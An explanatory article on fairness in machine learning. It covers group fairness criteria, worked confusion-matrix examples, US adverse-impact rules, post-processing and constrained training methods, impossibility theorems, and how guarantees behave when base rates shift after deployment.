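# Fairness guarantees and fairness audits in machine learning: why they disagree and how researchers try to reconcile them

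## What a fairness guarantee promises and what an audit measures

Fairness in machine learning is a branch of computer science and statistics that studies whether predictive models treat groups of people alike, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. A machine learning model finds patterns in past records and uses them to score new cases. Employers use these scores to assess job applicants, banks to assess borrowers, and courts in the United States to assess defendants. The scores can be skewed even if no programmer intended it, because the past records may reflect unequal treatment.

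A fairness guarantee is a proved statement that a model meets some fairness criterion, exactly or within a tolerance, if stated assumptions hold. A fairness audit is a measurement of how a system's outputs or decisions differ between groups. A model with a correct proof can still do badly in an audit. This can happen because the proof and the audit concern different quantities, or because they concern the same quantity but an assumption behind the proof is false where the model is used. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions, most of which are based on counting.

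### One confusion matrix for each group

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and a model selects whom to interview. Suppose also that somebody later finds out which applicants could have done the job well. In group A 50 of them could, and in group B 20. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. Here are the matrices for the two groups, side by side:

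| | A: selected | A: rejected | B: selected | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Unqualified | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

Qualified people whom the model selects are true positives, and those it rejects are false negatives. Unqualified people whom it selects are false positives, and the rest are true negatives. All the usual rates are fractions of these counts:

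| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

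The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 32/50, or 0.64.

Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in *Bias and Fairness* that some rates divide by the number of people with a given true outcome and others by the number with a given prediction. The difference matters because an employer can work out the positive predictive value by watching the people it hires, but not the true positive rate, since it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

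### Three criteria that pull apart

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in all groups. The model above fails it, because it selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and the model meets this requirement exactly. Predictive parity requires that among the people selected, the prediction is right equally often in every group. The model fails this too, because its predictions for selected people are right 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other.

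So a vendor could prove that this model satisfies equalized odds, an auditor could report an impact ratio of 0.64, and both would be correct.

Could the employer repair the model? Most models produce a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off above which it selects people. Changing cut-offs or outputs by group after training is called post-processing. Suppose group A's cut-off stays where it is and group B's moves:

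| Group B's cut-off | Selected | Qualified among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 12 | 60% | 4% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Original | 32 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Loose | 50 | 18 | 90% | 40% | 36% | 1.00 |

The strict cut-off gives predictive parity with group A, the original cut-off gives equalized odds, and the loose cut-off gives demographic parity. No cut-off gives all three, and a theorem shows that when base rates differ, no model can, however accurate it is.

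Each criterion can also conflict with intuition. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Half of each group is qualified, so the classifier selects half of each group and satisfies demographic parity, even though it rejects every qualified person in the second group. In their next example, the classifier makes no mistakes. It satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because half of one group and two thirds of the other are qualified and it selects them at those rates.

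Their loan example is harder to dismiss. A bank knows each person's true chance of repaying and lends to anyone whose chance is at least 75%, regardless of group. In one group the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the other from 50% to 100%. Among people who would have repaid, the bank turns away about 56% of the first group and 42% of the second. This difference violates equalized odds, even though many people would call a single cut-off on accurate chances fair.

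Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, and Procaccia and de Raaij observe that the field has not settled on one. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest starting from whom each kind of mistake harms. When a judge wrongly denies bail, the person flagged is harmed, so the main concern is false positives. An agency that distributes food subsidies harms people in need when it misses them, so false negatives are the main concern there.

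A separate family of criteria applies to individuals and requires that similar people get similar outcomes. These criteria avoid the choice between group rates, but someone has to define a numerical measure of how similar two people are, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio has a legal history in the United States. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Group B's ratio of 0.64 is well below the 0.8 threshold, so the employer should expect questions about its hiring procedure.

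The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces the law against job discrimination. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how that law applies to hiring tools that use AI, and cited the guidelines.

The Uniform Guidelines' standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their framework conflicts with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on employment, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII would not change, so an employer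 whose procedure has a disparate impact would still have to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

### How much a guarantee covers

For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the two selection rates, which is 18 percentage points in the example. A proof can bound this gap for the whole population, for a population known only through a sample, or for the training data alone.

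A population guarantee, such as a gap of at most 2 points, covers everyone the model could be asked to score. Proofs of such guarantees typically treat the relevant probabilities as known. In the loan example, the bank knew everybody's chance of repaying, but real lenders have only estimates.

A finite-sample guarantee is based on data from a limited number of people and allows for the chance that they are unrepresentative. Usually the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, the gap in the population is no larger than the gap in the sample plus a margin. A standard way to calculate the margin is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 30 points, so the measured gap of 18 points supports only an upper bound of 48 points on the true gap. With 10,000 people in each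 group and the same selection rates, the margin falls to about 3 points and the bound to 21. An upper bound that is computed from data and holds with a stated probability is called a certificate. The calculation requires a random sample from the population and a model that its developers finished before they looked at that sample.

A training-data guarantee covers only the records the model learned from. For example, a model that has memorised 200 past applicants could select all the qualified ones and none of the others. It would satisfy equalized odds perfectly on those 200 people, but that would not protect the next applicant. Rodolfa and colleagues similarly warn that fairness metrics in general "only apply to the sample and labels you have".

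### What an auditor can see

Audits differ mostly in what the auditor can access. An auditor with the code can check which inputs the model uses and where the cut-offs lie, and can run the model on any case, real or invented. But reading the code does not settle whether groups fare equally, because a model with no field for race may still sort people by race through other inputs, such as where they live. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to leave the sensitive fields out, and recommend measuring the model's performance in each group directly.

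Decision records show what a system decided about real people and sometimes what happened to them afterwards. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used such records to audit COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to the figures reproduced by Procaccia and de Raaij, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African American defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had labelled 28.0% of African American defendants who did reoffend as lower risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants who did. Both the false positive and false negative rates differed between the groups, so COMPAS failed equalized odds on these records. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis and maintained that the program was fair.

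Records also have gaps that more careful counting cannot fill. Rodolfa and colleagues note that in bail cases, outcomes are known only for people the court released. Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

An auditor without access to a system's code or records can still send it queries and compare the responses. Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta did this with Google's advertising in a 2015 paper that Procaccia and de Raaij summarise. They created simulated users, set half to male and half to female, and had them all visit popular job sites to look like job seekers. Then they recorded the advertisements each user saw on the Times of India homepage. An advertisement for executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,816 times to the male users and 311 times to the female users. Since the users were otherwise set up alike, the difference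 is good evidence that the gender setting affected the advertisements. The experiment doesn't show whether the advertiser's instructions or Google's own software caused the difference, and because the users were simulated, it can't show how many real women missed a job.

### Seven assumptions

A proof of fairness supports claims about how real people fare only under further assumptions. Audits depend on many of the same assumptions. For example, an audit based on last year's records describes the current system only if nothing relevant has changed since then.

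1. The population stays the same, meaning that the people or cases the model scores in use resemble those in the data that developers used to build or test it; a mismatch is called distribution shift. A city that trains a restaurant-hygiene model only on inspections that followed complaints may get poor predictions for restaurants that nobody complains about.

2. The recorded outcome is the one that matters, and not merely a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Police data contain arrests, so if officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more criminal than equally law-abiding people elsewhere.

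3. Group membership is known for the people whose rates the auditor or developer compares. A company that guesses gender from first names will put some of its applicants called Robin in the wrong group.

4. The unit of analysis is right, meaning that the rates cover the set of decisions in which unfairness would matter, such as one job opening or all of a vendor's clients. If a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, then with equal numbers of applicants the pooled rates are 50% for both.

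5. The model's output is the decision, with nobody in between who changes it. A hiring manager may accept the model's rejections when the candidate is a woman and overrule them when the candidate is a man.

6. The model does not change between the proof or audit and its use. A bank may test its credit model in January and receive a new version from its supplier in March.

7. There are enough data to tell a real difference between groups from chance. If only five people from a small minority apply for a job, one extra offer moves their selection rate by 20 points.

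## Proofs: how a guarantee is obtained and what it assumes

Researchers obtain fairness guarantees either by correcting a trained model or by building the fairness requirement into its training. Other proofs establish limits on what any method can achieve. Most of the algebra is short, and its assumptions matter more than its steps.

### Correcting a finished model

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to make any trained model satisfy equalized odds without retraining it. Suppose a lender's model has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups A and B, but a true positive rate of 80% in A and 60% in B. The model fails equalized odds because it accepts a larger share of A's good borrowers than of B's.

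Now suppose the lender follows the model for a random two thirds of A's applicants and accepts the remaining third by lottery, with a 20% chance each. A's rates become:

- True positive rate: 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%
- False positive rate: 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 20% = 20%

These are B's rates, so equalized odds now holds exactly.

The general method also uses only a person's group and the model's output, so the lender chooses two probabilities for each group: the chance of accepting someone the model accepted, and the chance of accepting someone it rejected. In the example these are about 73% and 7% for A, and 100% and 0% for B. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the possible choices for a group fill a four-sided region whose corners represent rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, following the model and doing the opposite of the model. Any point in both groups'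 regions gives equalized odds. Finding the one with the lowest expected loss is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

In the example, B's region lies entirely inside A's. If both kinds of mistake count equally, B's original rates are the best common point as long as between 25% and 67% of all applicants are good borrowers. Below that range it is better to reject everyone, and above it to accept everyone.

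The correction takes loans away from 20 of every 100 good borrowers in group A without helping group B. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-served group sets the performance for everyone, but they see an advantage in this because a lender that wants better predictions has to improve the model for that group.

If the model produces a score, the lender can use a different cut-off for each group. If no pair of fixed cut-offs equalizes both the true positive and false positive rates, the lender can choose at random between two cut-offs within a group. A weaker criterion, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates and can usually be met without randomness.

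### What the correction assumes

The calculation above treats the model's rates as exact. Hardt and colleagues justify this by noting that two groups and two outcomes leave only eight numbers to estimate, and a reasonably balanced sample gives them accurately. But estimates for small groups can be inaccurate. If the lender measured B's 60% on 50 good borrowers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 19 percentage points. If the true rate is 50%, the corrected system still accepts 60% of A's good borrowers and only 50% of B's. With 5,000 good borrowers, the margin would be about 2 points.

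The recorded outcomes must also measure what the guarantee is meant to cover. Suppose the lender records anyone who pays a month late as a defaulter, and many people in group B pay late because their wages are irregular. The correction then equalises acceptance rates among people who paid on time, but it may leave a gap between the groups among people who eventually repaid.

The lender needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, because only applicants in group A enter the lottery. If its records assign 10% of each group to the wrong group, the true positive rates are about 62% and 59%.

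Finally, the guarantee assumes that new applicants resemble those on whom the lender measured the rates. If a recession lowers the model's true positive rate in A to 70%, the same lottery produces true positive rates of 53% in A and 60% in B.

Even when all four assumptions hold, equalized odds can't determine whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds. In the first, the most accurate score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, it uses only income, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both worlds. An auditor who had only those three variables could not tell the worlds apart, although many people would object to the score in the first world and accept it in the second.

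### Building the requirement into training

Correcting a model after training can make it less accurate than necessary, because the correction uses only a person's group and the model's output. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) showed that the corrected model can be far worse than the best model that satisfies equalized odds.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead treats training as a game between two algorithms. One player trains a model, and the other sets a penalty for each fairness constraint. If the model selects too few women, for example, the second player raises the penalty for rejecting women, and the first trains a new model under the new penalties. After many rounds, the players approach a balance in which neither can gain much by changing its choice. For each decision, the final system picks at random from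 the models trained in all the rounds. It needs group labels only during training.

The method works for demographic parity and equalized odds, but not for predictive parity. Its constraints must compare rates among sets of people fixed in advance, such as all qualified women, whereas predictive parity concerns the people selected, who change with the model. Developers may impose several criteria at once, but the method guarantees nothing if those criteria contradict each other.

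Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system's error is close to the lowest possible under the constraints, and that it violates each constraint only slightly in the whole population. For equalized odds, the bound on the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples in the smallest combination of group and outcome. A data set of 10,000 people may contain only 50 qualified members of a minority, and the bound then depends more on those 50 than on the total.

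The constants in the theorem are also large. With two groups and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a tolerance of at least 3.8 divided by the square root of that smallest number, even for the simplest models. For 50 people, the tolerance must be more than 50 percentage points, which is practically no guarantee. A tolerance of 5 points requires at least 5,700 people in every combination. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues set tolerances between 0.1 and 10 points and checked the results on the quarter of the data they had kept out of training. With ordinary amounts of data, such a check is more informative about the model than the theorem is.

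### Satisfying a substitute for the constraint

Selection rates are hard to use in training because most training algorithms improve a model through many small adjustments. A small adjustment usually changes nobody's decision, so the selection rates stay the same and don't show whether the adjustment helped. Developers therefore often replace the original constraint with a smoother one, called a relaxation. A common relaxation requires the groups to have equal average scores instead of equal selection rates.

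Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a model can satisfy such a relaxation perfectly and still be very unfair. Here is a small example, in which the model selects everyone with a score above zero:

| | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Difference in average score | Selected in A | Selected in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
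| Everyone's score raised by 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 75% | 100% |

Both models satisfy the relaxed constraint, but one favours A by 50 percentage points and the other favours B by 25. Adding the same amount to everyone's score never changes the difference in averages, so it doesn't affect whether a model satisfies the relaxed constraint, however much it changes who gets selected.

The problem is worse for complex models, which can move the averages by giving a few people extreme scores. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on 1,000 records from the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Tightening the relaxed constraint had no effect on the real gap. It helped only when they forced the models to be simpler.

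They also examined a method with a proof that relates the relaxed constraint to the real one. On their example data, the method had a solution only when the permitted gap in selection rates was above 1.13. That gap can't exceed 1, so any classifier would have met the guarantee.

Their own method adds a penalty that favours one group or the other depending on its weight. They prove that the real gap changes smoothly with the weight. If one weight favours group A and another favours group B, some weight in between must give a gap of zero, and the method searches for it. The guarantee holds up to sampling error.

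### Testing the model before releasing it

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a kind of algorithm that can refuse to return a model. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A typical one works as follows:

1. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and the acceptable chance of it, for example a gap in selection rates above 10 points, with a chance of at most 5%.
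2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses one part to find a candidate model.
3. It measures the candidate's gap on the other part and adds a margin for chance.
4. If the total is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the candidate's measured gap is 3 points. With 1,000 held-out people in each group, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about 9 points. The total is about 12, so the user gets no model. With 2,000 people in each group and the same measured gap, the total falls to just under 10 and the candidate passes.

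Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 university students, predicting their grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

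This approach avoids some weaknesses of the earlier guarantees. It doesn't matter how complicated the candidate is or whether its training used a relaxation, because the final test measures the real quantity on new data. The test still depends on correct labels and groups, and on a population that stays the same.

The 95% guarantee means that the whole procedure returns an unfair model at most 5% of the time, not that at least 95% of the models it returns are fair. Suppose 100 companies use the procedure on a problem so hard that every candidate model is unfair. Up to about five would get an unfair model and the rest would get none, so every model returned would be unfair.

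Retrying after a failed test can also undermine the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 unfair candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

*Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 paper on a related method, points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't control a model that somebody else trained. An employer that buys a finished hiring model therefore can't use a Seldonian algorithm to control it.

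*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the idea to representations, which are numerical summaries of people that other developers can use to train their own models. The test has to cover models that don't exist yet, so the algorithm trains an adversary to look for an unfair use of the representation. The search for a candidate reuses the same data many times, which makes candidates look safer than they are, so more of them fail the final test. Widening the margin during the search reduces these failures.

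### Why no model meets every criterion

The impossibility theorem follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its positive predictive value. Out of N people, the model selects p × TPR × N who are qualified and (1 − p) × FPR × N who are not. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds that a selected person is qualified:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

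In the hiring example from the previous section, TPR / FPR was 80/20, or 4, in both groups. Group A's base rate of 50% means odds of 1, so its selected applicants had odds of 4, a predictive value of 80%. Group B's base rate of 20% means odds of 1/4, so its selected applicants had odds of 1, a predictive value of 50%.

Equalized odds makes the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate the same in both groups. Predictive parity makes the predictive value, the share of selected people who are qualified, the same. Predictive value depends only on that ratio and the base rate, so the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ. The one useful exception is a model that never selects an unqualified person, since its predictive value is 100% in every group.

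*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equivalent formula and applies it to the COMPAS scores of 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. In these records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Putting ProPublica's error rates into the formula gives predictive values of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. COMPAS was therefore close to predictive parity, which the company cited in its defence, but failed equalized odds.

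With those base rates, exact predictive parity would force the error rates to differ between the groups, but the court could choose how. If the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If the false positive rates were equal, COMPAS would have to correctly flag Black reoffenders about 61% as often as white reoffenders.

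Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that express probabilities. They consider three requirements:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of 70%, the outcome is true for 70%.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
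- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people for whom the outcome is false.

In this proof, y is the average score when the outcome is true, and x is the average score when it is false. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If x is above zero, then p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If x is zero, y must be 1, and the score predicts perfectly. The result holds for scores from any source, including human judgement.

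### How much small tolerances help

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The same algebra gives a bound for calibrated scores. If the balance requirements may fail by up to t points and the base rates differ by d points, then y − x, the gap between the average scores of people with a true outcome and people with a false one, must be at least 1 − t/d. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 10 points apart, the gap must be at least 50 points. A calibrated score based on the model for group A in the hiring example, which is right 80% of the time, falls short, with a gap of only 36 points.

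Predictive parity is easier to approximate than calibration because it covers only the people the model selects. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in a group with a base rate of 50%, so its predictive value is 80%. In a second group with a base rate of 40%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 17% give a predictive value of 76%, so all three measures are within 5 points of the first group's. But if the second group's base rate is 20%, keeping the predictive value and true positive rate within 5 points requires a false positive rate of 7% or less, at least 13 points below the first group's.

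Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested such tolerances by dividing each rate into steps of one percentage point and counting the combinations that satisfy the formula for two groups. As the tolerance rose from 0 to 10 points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. These counts depend on the step size and are of combinations of rates, not trained models. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when the groups' base rates were up to 10 points apart, and sometimes 20.

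Bell and colleagues found an exact formula for the case where overall accuracy replaces predictive value. If t is the tolerance and d is the gap in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that remain feasible is 4t/d − 4t²/d². With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, 75% of the pairs remain feasible.

They then took 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute from five real data sets, and asked whether a fair selection of people existed in which at least 30% of those selected were errors. In 29 cases it did, for at least some number of people selected. The base-rate gap alone did not decide the outcome:

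| Task and groups | Base rates | Selection sizes with a fair solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian language exam, women and men | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | None |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% of people |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, men and women | 45% and 90% | 5% to 10% of people |

A small gap between base rates matters more when the rates are low, because the formula uses odds. Going from 4.3% to 10.7% multiplies the odds by 2.7, while going from 45% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.5.

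These results weaken the theorem less than the count of 29 out of 32 suggests. The program that searched for fair selections used everyone's true outcome, which a real model has to predict. It showed only that a fair selection existed. Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone could find it from the information available beforehand.

A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. False positive rates of 2% and 7% meet a 5-point tolerance, but the model wrongly flags people in one group 3.5 times as often as in the other. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) measures unfairness by ratios for this reason.

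### Recent results on the limits

Than proves that if even the best possible rule makes mistakes in some group, a rule with equal error rates across groups can't have an overall error below that group's minimum. If the lowest achievable error is 20% in one group and 5% in the other, equal error rates mean an error of at least 20% in both. As with the lender's lottery, equality can come from making the better-served group worse off.

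Than also considers problems where a perfect rule exists but the algorithm has only a finite sample. For any learning algorithm, there is a population in which the expected ratio of the groups' error rates is at least 1/4, with a fixed floor replacing very small denominators. This bound doesn't prove the unavoidable disparity that Than infers from it, because equal error rates above the floor give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound. It fits better with the familiar result in learning theory that, without assumptions about the population, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn well from limited data.

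Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend the impossibility in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They show that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity conflict if both are required at every score and the score is informative but imperfect. They also prove that whenever the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal, a model that passes any finite list of criteria can still violate another. For example, a vendor may show that selection rates are equal at cut-offs of 50 and 70, but an employer may then use a cut-off of 60, where they differ.

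How much this matters depends on which criterion fails. Under the theorem, any difference in the average of some function of people's data counts as a failure, but many such differences would not seem unfair to anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that a well-chosen list limits the largest remaining difference, and that the limit tightens as the list grows.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) does not assume that base rates are fixed. In its model, people choose their behavior partly in response to the classifier and the rewards it offers. A lender could offer a larger reward for good credit to a group whose members find it costlier to repay, until both groups repay at the same rate. Equal error rates and predictive parity are then compatible. If one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, this works only if the lender offers the two groups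 different rewards, so they get unequal terms instead of unequal predictions. Otherwise, the same reward can work for both groups, though it may give people the wrong incentives. In either case, the lender would first have to know how costly repayment is for the people in each group.

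## Proofs about deployment: changed populations and uncertain group labels

The guarantees in the previous section hold for the population the developer's data came from. A hospital may build a model on patients from 2019 and still use it in 2023, after a disease has become more common in one group but not in another. Whether the guarantee still holds in 2023 depends on the fairness criterion and on what has changed.

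### When base rates change

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where each group's base rate may change, but the mix of features among people in that group with a given outcome does not. For example, the proportion of patients in group A who are sick may differ between 2019 and 2023, but the mix of symptoms and test results stays the same among the sick patients and among the healthy ones.

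Under this assumption, equalized odds carries over exactly. A group's true positive rate depends only on its sick patients, so it can't change if their data follow the same pattern and the model stays the same. The same is true of the false positive rate, which depends only on healthy patients. The argument also covers equal opportunity and the two balance requirements of Kleinberg and colleagues, because these also compare people with the same true outcome.

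Selection rates can change, because they combine both kinds of people:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Here is an example in which only group B's base rate changes:

| | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 88% |
| Group B, before | 25% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 44% |
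| Group B, after | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The model satisfies demographic parity at first. After the change, the same model selects 50% of B and 40% of A, so A's impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.80, exactly the four-fifths threshold. The false positive rates still differ by 20 points, as they did before the change, so existing violations of equalized odds carry over too. The gap in predictive value shrinks from 44 to 18 points, so the change makes the model worse on demographic parity but better on predictive parity.

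Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity survives a change in base rates only if the change happens to shift both groups' selection rates equally or the model's decisions are unrelated to the outcome. Each additional point on a group's base rate raises its selection rate by the difference between its true and false positive rates, which is 0.6 points for A and 0.4 for B. B's increase of 25 points therefore adds 10 points to its selection rate, and A's base rate would have to rise by 16.7 points to have the same effect. If both base rates rise by 10 points, parity fails because the model selects 46% of A and 44% of B. Parity also fails if both base rates rise by a fifth, which gives selection rates of 46% and 42%, although a remark in the paper suggests that proportional changes preserve it.

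Predictive parity is also fragile. It lasts only if the change multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by the same factor in both groups, as follows from the odds formula in the previous section.

Accuracy also depends on base rates, even under equalized odds. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *On Demographic Group Fairness Guarantees in Deep Learning*, split a group's error into errors on positive cases and errors on negative cases, each weighted by how common those cases are in the group. If a model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in every group, it misclassifies 15% of a group with a base rate of 25% and 20% of a group with a base rate of 50%.

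### How plausible the stability assumption is

Asiaee and Aryan think their assumption is most plausible when people's risk or exposure changes but the relation between features and outcomes does not. An infection spreading through one neighbourhood may be an example, since more people fall ill but the symptoms stay the same.

A group's base rate can also rise because doctors start to diagnose milder cases. Suppose this doubles the base rate in group B from 25% to 50%. If the model detects 70% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones, its true positive rate in B falls to 55%. In group A it is still 70%, so equalized odds no longer holds.

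The assumption is even harder to defend when the features help cause the outcome, as income affects whether a borrower repays. Suppose 90% of high-income and 50% of low-income borrowers repay, and a lender's model accepts only people with high incomes. If half of a group has a high income, the model accepts 64% of those who would repay. If a recession reduces the high-income share to a quarter, the model accepts only 38% of those who would repay. The chance of repaying at each income level has not changed, but a larger share of those who would repay now have low incomes. A recession that hits only one group would therefore break equalized odds.

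A developer who knows some outcomes in the new population can test the assumption by measuring the true and false positive rates again. Without outcomes, the developer can only check it partially. A group's selection rate must lie between its false and true positive rates, so if the assumption holds, the model in the first example must select between 30% and 70% of group B. If it selects only 20%, the assumption is false. But passing this check proves little. In the recession example, the assumption fails badly, yet the model selects 25% of the group after the change, which is between the group's old false and true positive rates of 17% and 64%.

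In the published experiments, which used synthetic data and the Adult data set, Asiaee and Aryan created the shift themselves in a way that satisfies the assumption. On the synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to over 0.2. These results confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often changes in real populations satisfy the assumption.

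*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) took models trained on 2014 data to predict income in US states and applied them to real data from 2018. This could lower their accuracy and widen the demographic parity gap. Changes in either base rates or features could cause this effect, so the result doesn't test the assumption. Real shifts can also reverse the direction of a bias, as happened with a welfare model in Amsterdam between its tests and a live pilot.

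### Resetting the cut-offs

Asiaee and Aryan also propose an algorithm, TAP-GPPS, that restores demographic parity without any outcomes from the new population. It needs old data with outcomes, new data without them, and everyone's group. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the old data and adjust its scores so that they express accurate probabilities.
2. Estimate each group's new base rate by running the selection-rate formula backwards. If the model now selects 50% of group B, the estimate is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 50%.
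3. Correct each person's probability for the new base rate. When B's base rate rises from 25% to 50%, the odds rise from 1/3 to 1, so the algorithm multiplies everyone's odds in B by 3. A probability of 40% becomes 67%.
4. For a range of possible selection rates, find the cut-off in each group that gives that rate. Then choose the rate with the lowest estimated error.

The estimate in the second step is sensitive to noise when the model is weak, because it divides any error in the measured selection rate by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For group B this difference is 0.4, so an error of 2 points in the selection rate becomes 5 points in the base rate. With a difference of 0.1, the same error would become 20 points.

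Asiaee and Aryan prove that the estimated fairness gap approaches the true one as the samples grow. They leave the constants in their bound unspecified, so it doesn't give a numerical guarantee. In their synthetic test, about 500 people with unknown outcomes per group were enough to bring the gap below 5 points.

The algorithm greatly reduced the demographic parity gap in their experiments, at some cost in accuracy:

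| Data and new base rates of the two groups | Gap without TAP-GPPS | Gap with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 50% and 30% | 10.6 points | 2.0 points | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| Adult, 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Adult, 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |

On the synthetic data, the gap in equalized odds, defined here as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, rose from 3 to 15 points. The gap in predictive value rose from 14 to 23 points.

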